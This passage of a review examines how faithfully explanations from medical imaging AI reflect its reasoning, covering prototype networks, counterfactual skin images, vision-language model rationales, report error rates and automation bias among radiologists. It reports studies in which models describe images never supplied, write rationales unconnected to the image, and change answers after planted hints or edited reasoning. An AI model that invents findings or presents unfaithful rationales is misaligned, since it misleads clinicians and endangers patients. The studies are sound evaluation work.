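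The names described the type of scan, the body part, the patient's demographics and similar features. The dataset contained no cases of disease, so we can't tell from the study whether the method finds useful diagnostic signs. Other researchers have used the method in work closer to diagnosis. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied it to a radiology model, and *CXR-LanIC* (2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier with explanations in words.

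For now, sparse autoencoders look more useful to auditors than to clinicians. A feature that responds to a type of scanner could be an early sign that the network relies on a shortcut. The auditor would still have to change or remove that feature across many images and measure the effect on the diagnosis, because a network can represent something without using it. A clinician who saw "older patient, chest CT" beside a score could confirm both facts but would learn almost nothing about whether the diagnosis was right.

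### Similar cases in mammography

Radiologists can also justify a diagnosis by comparison. A breast mass with spiky edges is more likely to be cancer than one with smooth edges, and a radiologist might support such a judgement by pointing to an earlier case. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that works similarly, comparing each new mass with stored prototypes, which are examples of different kinds of edge from its training images.

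*Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021) sets out the steps. The network represents each patch of the new image as a list of numbers, z, and calculates its distance from each prototype, p:

d = √(Σᵢ (zᵢ − pᵢ)²)

A smaller distance means a higher similarity. The network uses the similarities to classify the edge and then to decide whether the mass is malignant. The radiologist sees the new mass beside the closest prototypes and can dismiss the prediction if the comparison looks wrong. Barnett and colleagues reported that their network classified edges as accurately as a black box trained on the same data. A successor, *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), uses prototypes of different sizes to capture finer details.

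The weakness of this method is that a small distance may not mean the edges are similar. Suppose the list has only two numbers, and a new patch is (2, 1). Its distance is 1 from a spiky prototype at (2, 2) and 5 from a smooth one at (5, 5), so the network treats the edge as spiky. Neither number is labelled, so they may represent the shape of the edge or the graininess of images from a particular machine. If that machine took most of the spiky training examples, a smooth mass imaged on it could end up closest to a spiky prototype.

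A radiologist would probably notice that mismatch. The problem is much harder to notice when the new mass is spiky but the network has matched it on graininess. The two images look alike and the diagnosis may be right, but the explanation is unfaithful, however convincing it looks. From a single case, a radiologist can judge whether two edges look similar, but not whether the network matched the images because of those edges. An auditor could test this by changing the graininess of many images and checking whether the closest prototypes change.

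### Altering skin photographs until the diagnosis changes

A counterfactual image, usually produced by a generative model, shows how a picture would have to differ for the classifier to give another result. If the classifier labels a skin lesion "malignant" only after the generator darkens it, the classifier may be using the lesion's color. Such images could reveal influences that a heat map can't show, such as the lighting of the entire photograph.

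Alex DeGrave, who also led the COVID-19 shortcut study, used this approach to audit five skin cancer classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, describes the method in detail. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared in December 2023. The team trained generators to make realistic images that the classifier gave a chosen score, and that stayed close enough to the original for the generator to approximately restore it.

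For each image, the researchers made one version that a classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Two dermatologists removed pairs with visible faults, which left 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and 92 ordinary photographs. The dermatologists then recorded how the two versions differed for each of the five classifiers, without knowing which version had been labelled malignant.

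The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion. The classifiers were usually more likely to label darker lesions "malignant", which agrees with how dermatologists judge them. They also responded to hair and skin texture around the lesion, and to a pink tint over the whole photograph, none of which dermatologists normally use. In one case, the app Scanoma mistook a benign lesion for melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

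The researchers tested their conclusions about pink tint without the generator by altering all 20,260 images in their dermatoscope collection with ordinary color correction and running the classifiers again. Pinker images received higher malignancy scores from Scanoma and lower ones from another classifier, DeepDerm, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. A drop of that size would take a score from 0.62 to 0.45, so a different camera setting could reverse a diagnosis.

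The audit also found that Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which version of an image looked malignant, even though other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier can therefore respond to signs that dermatologists recognize and still be a worse choice for patients.

### Google's expert panel

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied a related method, StylEx, to eight tasks at Google involving chest X-rays, retinal photographs and photographs of the front of the eye. StylEx changes one visual property at a time, and the team kept the properties that most often shifted the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each might mean.

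Some properties were familiar signs of disease. An enlarged heart raised the predicted probability that a chest X-ray was abnormal, and spokes in the lens raised the predicted probability of a cataract. Others were almost certainly shortcuts. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low levels of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Low hemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the person was female. A heat map might not have exposed this shortcut, because doctors check the lining of the eyelid for signs of anemia, so a highlighted area near the eyelid would seem reasonable.

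The exposure of a chest X-ray affected whether the classifier labeled it abnormal. The paper attributes abnormal labels to underexposure in its abstract but to overexposure in its results. The panel suspected that the cause was portable X-rays, which vary more in quality and which hospitals often use for sicker patients.

The panel's interpretations are hypotheses, and some don't fit the results well. For a network that predicted race, a higher collarbone lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. The panel considered whether portable X-rays, in which the collarbone sits higher, could explain this. But Black patients have higher rates of hospitalization, so this should have raised the probability. The panel suggested that an unusual mix of patients in the training data might explain the result.

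### Whether the generator adds changes of its own

A counterfactual image is generated by a second neural network, so some of its differences from the original may reflect that network instead of the classifier. *TACE* (2024), which proposes an alternative for tumors, criticizes StylEx for often changing the shape of the organ. A radiologist could then wrongly conclude that the classifier had responded to the organ's shape.

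DeGrave and colleagues took several precautions against this. They compared the benign and malignant versions with each other, not with the original, because a fault that the generator adds to every image would appear in both. They also modified an earlier method that could change details irrelevant to the classifier. When they retrained the generators, they found that the same properties varied.

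These measures don't separate properties that tend to change together. The malignant versions often had darker skin around the lesion, especially for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The classifier may give more malignant results for people with dark skin, or it may be responding to dim lighting. The researchers could not tell which, and considered both possibilities concerning.

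The developers also partly choose how much the image changes. They adapted a method that penalizes images the generator cannot convert back to the original. The recommended weight for this penalty was 100, but they lowered it to 3 so that people could see the differences. A subtle influence on the classifier might need a different setting, or might never be visible.

A visible change to an image does not necessarily cause the new diagnosis. Kim and colleagues altered a photograph imperceptibly and made a network 99% confident that it showed a zebra. A generator could in principle darken a lesion while also adding a faint pattern that causes most of the change in diagnosis. Such a pattern cannot fully explain the effect of the pink tint, because the color experiment changed only the color and still moved the scores. Most of the other properties have not been tested this way, since no tool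 can reliably add skin grooves, for example, to a photograph without changing anything else.

Newer methods often use diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) applied them to pathology in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*. Experts found the retinal images realistic in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models*. Realistic images are easier to interpret, but realism is a form of plausibility, and a realistic image can still misrepresent what the classifier used.

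A clinician could check whether the change in an altered image of a patient makes medical sense. If adding eyeliner changed the result from normal to "low hemoglobin", the clinician would have good reason to distrust the classifier. But a sensible change, such as a darker lesion, would not show that this patient's diagnosis was right. Lang and colleagues say that their method is not a tool for clinical practice and may not consistently explain a particular result.

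Auditors can learn more because they can count how often a property changes across many patients and then test that property separately. However, each generator for the skin classifiers took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor. A generator learns from a particular classifier, so an auditor might have to train a new generator after a software update.

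## Written rationales and generated reports

A concept bottleneck can report only the signs its developers chose, and altered images require an expert to describe the differences. A vision-language model generates its own description. Beside the label "pneumonia", it might add "hazy opacity in the right lower lung". A radiologist can check in seconds whether the opacity is on the film, but it is much harder to find out whether the model used it to produce the label.

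### From pixels to sentences

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called image tokens, and a language model processes these together with the tokens that represent words. The encoder in MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 256 image tokens, or one for every 3,136 pixels, according to *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025). Some models also have a small network, called a projector, that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use.

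The language model then writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image I, the question q and the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(text) = ∏ₜ P(wₜ | I, q, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Each word in a generated report depends on the earlier words as well as on the image. After "no pneumothorax", the words "or pleural effusion" are likely in almost any chest X-ray report, and a model can produce them using very little information from the image.

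Developers train the model on images paired with radiologists' reports, adjusting its weights to make the words of each report more probable. Reports list findings but seldom explain how the radiologist reached them. To address this, *CheXthought* (2026) provides 103,592 human reasoning traces for 50,312 chest X-rays, along with data on where the readers looked.

Newer systems often add reinforcement learning. *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* describes training MedGemma-4B first on examples of written reasoning, then with Group Relative Policy Optimization. In this method, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If two of four answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the two right answers more likely. When the score depends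 only on the final answer, a correct answer scores the same whether the description written with it is accurate or invented.

### Drafts, boxes and reasoning

These models produce three kinds of text that a clinician might use to check a diagnosis. The first is a drafted report, which lists findings in the usual format and which a radiologist then edits and signs. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compares this review to a senior radiologist verifying a trainee's report.

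A region-linked report attaches a box on the image to some or all of its sentences. An example in *CURE* (2026) reads "Slight residual atelectasis in the right pulmonary base", followed by the numbers 0.29, 0.66, 0.18 and 0.20. The box's center is 29% of the way across the image and 66% of the way down, and the box covers 18% of the width and 20% of the height. (It is on the left of the picture because the patient faces the viewer.)

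In step-by-step reasoning, a model writes out its reasoning before answering a question such as "Is there a pleural effusion?" The form of this reasoning depends partly on the developer's instructions. *X-Ragent* (2026) includes one prompt instructing the model to describe the key findings before reasoning towards an answer, and another requesting only a few sentences.

All three give a radiologist more to check than a score does. If a draft mentions an opacity in the right lower lung, no pleural effusion and a normal heart, the radiologist can check each statement separately and correct one without discarding the others. Statements that something is absent take longer to check because the radiologist has to search the whole area.

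Text that matches the film can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Suppose a hospital's marker on the film makes the model more likely to write "pneumonia". Reports of pneumonia often mention an opacity, so the model may mention one too, and the patient may have one. The radiologist would then see a correct diagnosis and a correct description, with no sign that the marker had influenced the model.

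Reasoning that appears to move around the image may not record what the model examined either. One prompt in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) has a language model insert boxes into reasoning that has already been written. The model must keep the original wording and place each box just before the sentence about that region, so the result looks like a radiologist inspecting one area after another.

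### Testing a rationale

Suppose a model answers that a film shows pneumonia and gives an opacity in the right lower lung as its reason. Researchers can test that account by changing one thing at a time:

1. Remove the film or substitute another patient's. Without a film, the model should decline to answer. With a normal film, it should answer "no pneumonia" and no longer describe an opacity.
2. Erase the opacity and leave the rest of the film alone. The answer should change, unless the film has other signs of pneumonia.
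3. Add a misleading hint, such as a note that a senior radiologist considers the film normal. If the hint changes the answer, the rationale should mention it.
4. Edit the rationale so that it describes clear lungs, then have the model complete the answer. If the answer depends on the rationale, it should become "no pneumonia".

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any images. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, they described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the team added instructions like those researchers commonly use in evaluations, the rate was 90% to 100% for most models.

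The invented findings were also more often diseases than normal results. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload failed unnoticed, a clinician could get a detailed and alarming description of an image the model never received.

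Models can score well on image-based tests even when the images are removed. Across six benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Some of the explanations it wrote were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. We learn little about radiology from these results, but they show that neither a high score nor a convincing rationale proves that a model used the image.

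Other researchers have found the same behavior. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), several models described abnormalities in heart tracings when given a blank placeholder. Sometimes a model gave the same answer for two different images and supported it with contradictory descriptions, which suggests that the answer came before the descriptions. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, gives an example of GPT-5 fabricating a rationale when asked to explain an answer it had given without an image.

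Late-2026 models did much better in one test. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, with a plain grey image in 183 cases. None reported the finding, and each requested a better image. However, the instructions offered that request as an option, and a grey image is not the same as a missing attachment. The result shows that good instructions can prevent the failure in current models, but not that the failure has disappeared from everyday use.

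An image from the wrong patient may be harder to catch than a blank one. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) found that models' average confidence in their yes-or-no answers was about 0.79 with no image or a black one, and 0.90 with a random medical image. A clinician relying on the confidence score would get no warning of the mix-up.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

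In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as whether a film showed an effusion, and replaced the film with another patient's that had either the same label for that finding or the opposite one. If every label were correct, a perfect reader would always change its answer after an opposite-label swap and never after a same-label swap.

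| Model | Answers changed, same label | Answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen clearly used the film, but when the correct answer reversed, they still repeated about half of the answers they had originally got right. Mistral changed its answers almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question.

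A text-only version of MedGemma, which received no films, answered 55.3% of all the questions correctly, ahead of both Mistral and LLaVA-Med. It scored 91.8% on a block of questions where every finding was present, because it usually answered "yes". Some apparent failures may be labeling errors, since many of the labels come from MIMIC-CXR, and two radiologists often disputed that dataset's labels in the study described earlier. But labeling errors can't explain all of the failures, because two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

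Reinforcement learning may make a model's answers depend less on the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 medical questions. Reinforcement learning on images and text raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%. But it lowered the share of answers that changed when the team substituted a random image, from 48.2% to 39.8%.

The team also found that, depending on the version, 68% to 74% of responses contained a visual claim that the question had not supplied, such as "irregular" or "in the left upper lobe". In 38% to 43% of all responses, the model made such a claim but gave the same answer with the random image. Some of these claims may still have been based on the original image, because two patients can both have a normal liver, which makes the same answer right for both. The accuracy gain is also small for 400 questions. Still,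 one would expect this pattern from a reward that depends only on the final answer.

### Erasing the lesion

Substituting another patient's film changes the whole image. Gurram and colleagues made a narrower change by using software to replace the lesion with ordinary-looking tissue. Editing can leave traces, so they also made a control image in which the same software filled a region of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact.

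They calculated an "evidence sensitivity gap", which is the share of erased images on which the model denied the finding or referred the case, minus the same share for control images. A model scores zero if it always gives the same answer or if it denies the finding whenever it detects an edit. A model that denies 90.4% of erased lesions and 14.6% of intact ones scores 0.758.

The main test included 219 lesions in colonoscopy images, X-rays, ultrasound, MRI and CT. The nine commercial models were right on 82.9% to 88.8% of images with a lesion, so accuracy on these images barely separated them. After the lesions were erased, the models still reported the finding in 41.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 61.6% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of images. The nine models' gaps ranged from 0.269 to 0.470.

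These percentages overstate the problem somewhat. About half the questions asked only whether there was an abnormality, and "yes" is correct if another one remains. Erasure also sometimes failed, and a radiologist and a gastroenterologist who didn't know which images were edited still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. But in the 20 images they judged free of the finding, the nine models still reported it 43.3% of the time on average. The sample is small, the gastroenterologist is a co-author, and more radiologists are still reading the images. Even so, many answers clearly did not depend on the lesion alone. The study scored answers, not rationales, but a rationale that attributes the answer to a polyp can't be the full explanation if the answer stays the same without the polyp.

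The team tried to fix this by training a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images. It reported only 9.6% of erased lesions and was about as accurate as the commercial models on images with a lesion. On unedited colonoscopy frames from the same patients, with and without a polyp, its gap was 0.243, the same as before training. It also missed all 100 cases of pneumothorax in a separate set of X-rays. A developer could therefore report an excellent result on edited images for a model that had not improved on unedited ones. A later version of MedScope-4B, trained on both edited and unedited images, reached 0.612 on colonoscopy frames from a new hospital, against 0.526 for Gemini 4 Argon, a difference that could be due to chance.

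### Planted hints and edited reasoning

Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, collected the reasoning that LLaVA-Med and MedGemma wrote about radiology images. They kept the images the same and had another language model change one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as changing an enlarged heart to a normal one. They also recorded the answer that the edited text implied.

The researchers tested the effect of a hint by adding the edited text to the question under different labels. LLaVA-Med changed 26.8% of its answers when the label was "a senior radiologist's note" and 25.3% when it was "a medical student's note", with no clear difference between the two. MedGemma changed 46.1% and 42.5% respectively, a small but statistically significant difference. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 47.6% when the text came with an instruction to trust it. A mistake in a referral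 letter might have a similar effect.

This experiment recorded only the answers, so it can't show whether the models' explanations would have mentioned following the hint. In an earlier study described by Bhowal and Mahanta, Moll and colleagues added a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box to chest X-ray questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Hints in text shifted the explanations more than hints in the image, and a model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its explanations.

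Bhowal and Mahanta then placed the edited text where the model's own reasoning would normally go and had the model write only the answer. LLaVA-Med gave the answer the edit implied 73.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% when the question presented the same text as evidence to trust. MedGemma's figures were 61.6% and 55.9%. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the clinical content of the edits was what changed the answers.

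Both models followed edits about left and right less often than edits overall. LLaVA-Med followed 17.2% of them, its lowest rate for any kind of detail, and MedGemma followed 47.4%, though each figure is based on fewer than 40 questions. A rationale that names the left lung may therefore have little connection with the model's answer about that lung. Confusing left and right can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

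Bhowal and Mahanta's experiment shows that the text of a rationale can determine the answer once it is there, but not where the text came from. They therefore go too far in concluding that an auditor who reads a rationale with a high score on this test is reading what produced the answer. LLaVA-Med had the higher score here, yet a LLaVA-Med model of the same size did not use the X-ray at all in the tests by Lotfinia and colleagues. A rationale can faithfully explain the last step, from text to answer, and still be unrelated to the image. Replacing the image with a grey one also made both models follow the planted evidence more often.

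### Error rates in generated chest X-ray reports

A radiologist editing a draft mainly needs to know how often it is wrong. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, studied 478 emergency patients in Seoul who had an X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Three chest radiologists, who did not know the source of each report, rated reports from five models and the hospital's own radiologists. In the table, a "serious miss" is an unacceptable and clinically significant disagreement with the report. An acceptable report needs minor changes at most.

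| Source of report | Serious miss | Acceptable | Unsupported information | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 10 |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 275 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 19 |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 46 |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 32 |

AIRead did better than the radiologists, but two of the five authors are affiliated with Soombit.ai, the company that makes it. The comparison may also be unfair to the radiologists, because residents wrote most of the reports until early 2024, when a strike left senior doctors with extra shifts.

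The column on unsupported information counts what the study calls hallucinations, which are only those statements that nobody could derive from a single frontal film, such as a comparison with an earlier film. A report of pneumonia that isn't there would normally count as a misreading instead, so AIRead's 0.3% is not the share of its reports that contained a false finding. AIRead's reports described a lung opacity in 65 of the 221 patients whose CT scans showed none.

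The clarity of a report did not indicate its accuracy. The raters judged 88.0% of Lingshu's reports to be clearly written, compared with 78.1% of the radiologists' reports, but Lingshu had the most serious misses.

A larger study found a narrower gap between AI and radiologists. According to the systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers accepted 70.5% of AI chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They found false positives in 11.3% of the AI reports and 9.7% of the radiologists', and missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. Several readers rated the same reports, so these percentages are shares of ratings, not patients.

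### How report scores mislead

Expert ratings are expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic scores that compare a generated report with the one a radiologist wrote. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses several. ROUGE-L is higher when more words appear in the same order in both reports. CheXbert F1 converts each report into a list of findings and compares the lists, and RadGraph F1 compares findings together with details such as location.

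Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is a small right pleural effusion". A draft with "left" instead of "right" shares six of seven words in order and scores 0.86 on ROUGE-L. "Minor fluid around the right lung" means much the same as the original but shares only the word "right", so it scores 0.15. CheXbert's labels don't record the side, so CheXbert F1 would miss the error too. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* points out that such an error could send a doctor to the wrong side of the chest.

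Even if a scoring method compared the meaning of both reports perfectly, it would still use one radiologist's report as the truth. If the radiologist left out an old rib fracture because it didn't matter, a draft that correctly mentions it loses points.

A checker can avoid this by using the image. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes RAD-LINTER, which compares each statement with the score from an image classifier. In a controlled test, it correctly classified 98.5% of pairs as consistent or inconsistent, compared with 80.5% for a set of fixed rules. But RAD-LINTER measures only agreement with the classifier, so it could flag a correct report if the classifier relies on a shortcut. Radiologists have not yet judged how useful its flags are.

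Ratings by radiologists can also mislead. In *CPVB-RG* (2026), radiologists judged 89.6% of 135 generated reports "overall correct", but that figure includes reports with minor omissions, and only 60.7% were completely correct. For *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists sorted generated reports by risk and agreed on 55% of them, so an error rate based on one radiologist's ratings might have been quite different with another radiologist.

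Error counts are also a poor measure of harm. *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors in reports, all intended to be clinically significant, but radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. A harmless invented finding still matters for verification, because the image doesn't support it.

### Sentences with boxes

Region-linked reports are quicker to check because the radiologist knows where to look. Researchers score both the text and the boxes that mark the regions. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) describes RadFact, which uses a language model to check whether each sentence follows from the reference report and whether its box is in the right place.

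Suppose a model writes ten sentences, each with a box. Eight are true, and six of those have a well-placed box. Then 75% of the true sentences have a well-placed box, but 60% of all the sentences are true and have one. RadFact reports versions of both figures, and a reader who sees only the higher one could overlook the false sentences.

*Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) compares the models' boxes with radiologists' boxes. Each box's score is the share of 20 overlap thresholds, from 0 to 0.95, that it passes, so a box with an overlap of 0.42 passes nine and scores 0.45. If the report doesn't mention the finding, the score is zero. As a control, the researchers score an average of the radiologists' boxes from other patients, much as Arun and colleagues did for heat maps. One of the models, RGRG, gives each sentence the box of its anatomical region, which could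 be far larger than the abnormality.

Neither scoring method tests whether the sentence was based on the region in the box. A researcher could test this by covering the region and generating the report again. Lotfinia and colleagues did something similar with yes-or-no questions, blacking out the region a radiologist had marked. The models' confidence was no higher for correct answers that depended on that region than for those that didn't, so a clinician could not have used it to tell which answers depended on the region.

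### Products that draft reports

In June 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough Device designation to First Read, Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). On November 27, Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own drafting software, which uses the current scan, earlier scans, the patient's history and previous reports.

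The designation gives the manufacturer more contact with the FDA during development and priority in the review, but it is not clearance to sell the device. The manufacturer still has to show that the device is safe and effective. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* states that only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorization.

Neither product appears to have received clearance by early December 2026. In September, the FDA cleared chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, but Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes it as a tool for detecting and locating abnormalities, not for drafting reports. The agency is still consulting on how to regulate generative AI.

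The companies' own figures are mostly about speed. In a pilot study, Harrison.ai's drafts cut reporting time by 49%. The company also found that its drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. A hospital would also need to know how many false findings the drafts contained, but the announcement gives no figure.

Some radiologists already work with AI drafts on a large scale. In Hall (2026), *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies cites eight million reports, with efficiency gains of 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays. Her monitoring method, like the Assess-AI registry, compares AI results with final reports, but a radiologist also reviews a sample of cases, including some where the two agree. That sample matters more for drafts than for ordinary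 classifiers, because an error the radiologist misses in a draft stays in the final report and then counts as agreement.

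## What explanations do to clinicians' accuracy

An explanation is useful to a clinician if it leads them to follow the software's correct outputs more often and its wrong outputs less often. An explanation does not have to be faithful to do this, as Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example showed.

Many studies measure trust or satisfaction instead of accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging, and four found that explanations were associated with greater trust. But a clinician who trusts the software more will probably follow it more often, including when it is wrong.

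### Persuasion and discrimination

Suppose a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 X-rays with help from a classifier that gets 80 of them right. Because there are only two possible answers, she is correct whenever she overrules a wrong one. The table gives invented results for three situations.

| | No explanation | Explanation that only persuades | Explanation that helps her discriminate |
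|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (80 films) | 48 (60%) | 56 (70%) | 56 (70%) |
| Follows wrong advice (20 films) | 6 (30%) | 8 (40%) | 4 (20%) |
| Difference between the two rates | 30 points | 30 points | 50 points |
| Correct answers (100 films) | 62 | 68 | 72 |

The persuasive explanation raises her agreement with right and wrong advice by the same 10 points, so she is no better at telling them apart. She still gets six more films right, because most of the advice is right. If p is the share of advice that is right, the change in her accuracy is:

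change = p × (rise in following right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in following wrong advice)

In this example, her accuracy would rise by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. If the classifier were right half the time, the same explanation would not change her accuracy. If it were right 20% of the time, her accuracy would fall by 6 points.

An experiment can therefore find that an explanation improved accuracy when it only made people more likely to accept the advice. To tell the difference, researchers have to include wrong advice and report those results separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice, as it acknowledges, so any explanation that increased agreement would have looked beneficial.

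*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports a result much like the middle column. In its experiment on AI advice that combines several kinds of data, written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not significantly change the rate at which people overruled wrong advice, which was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper counts this as an improvement in appropriate reliance but cautions against concluding that the explanations helped people distinguish good advice from bad.

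### How wrong advice affects radiologists

Explanations would matter less if radiologists reliably ignored wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

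| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. The figures also compare accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones, not with unaided accuracy, so some of the gap may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists.

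*Automation bias in action*, a smaller study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from the UK's national breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with commercial AI software, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% when reading alone to 39% with the software.

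The readers also looked slightly less closely at those cancers. With the software, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second instead of 0.47, and the average pause lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences are small compared with the 32-point drop in sensitivity. Perhaps readers often looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

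The software's false alarms didn't mislead the readers in the same way. On healthy women's mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. On one of these mammograms, six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area when they read alone, but only two did with the software. It displayed three prompts with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

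Another eye-tracking study, with 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, was more encouraging. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported similar reading times (29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 with it) and comparable sensitivity (81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it). RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reported that the radiologists focused more on suspicious areas when they had AI. This helps when the software marks the right areas, but an average over all cases can hide what happens when it doesn't.

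Radiologists may not defer to AI more than to people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

### Heat maps for deliberately biased models

If a model relies on an irrelevant feature, a good heat map should show it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians would notice such a feature. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia,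 heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

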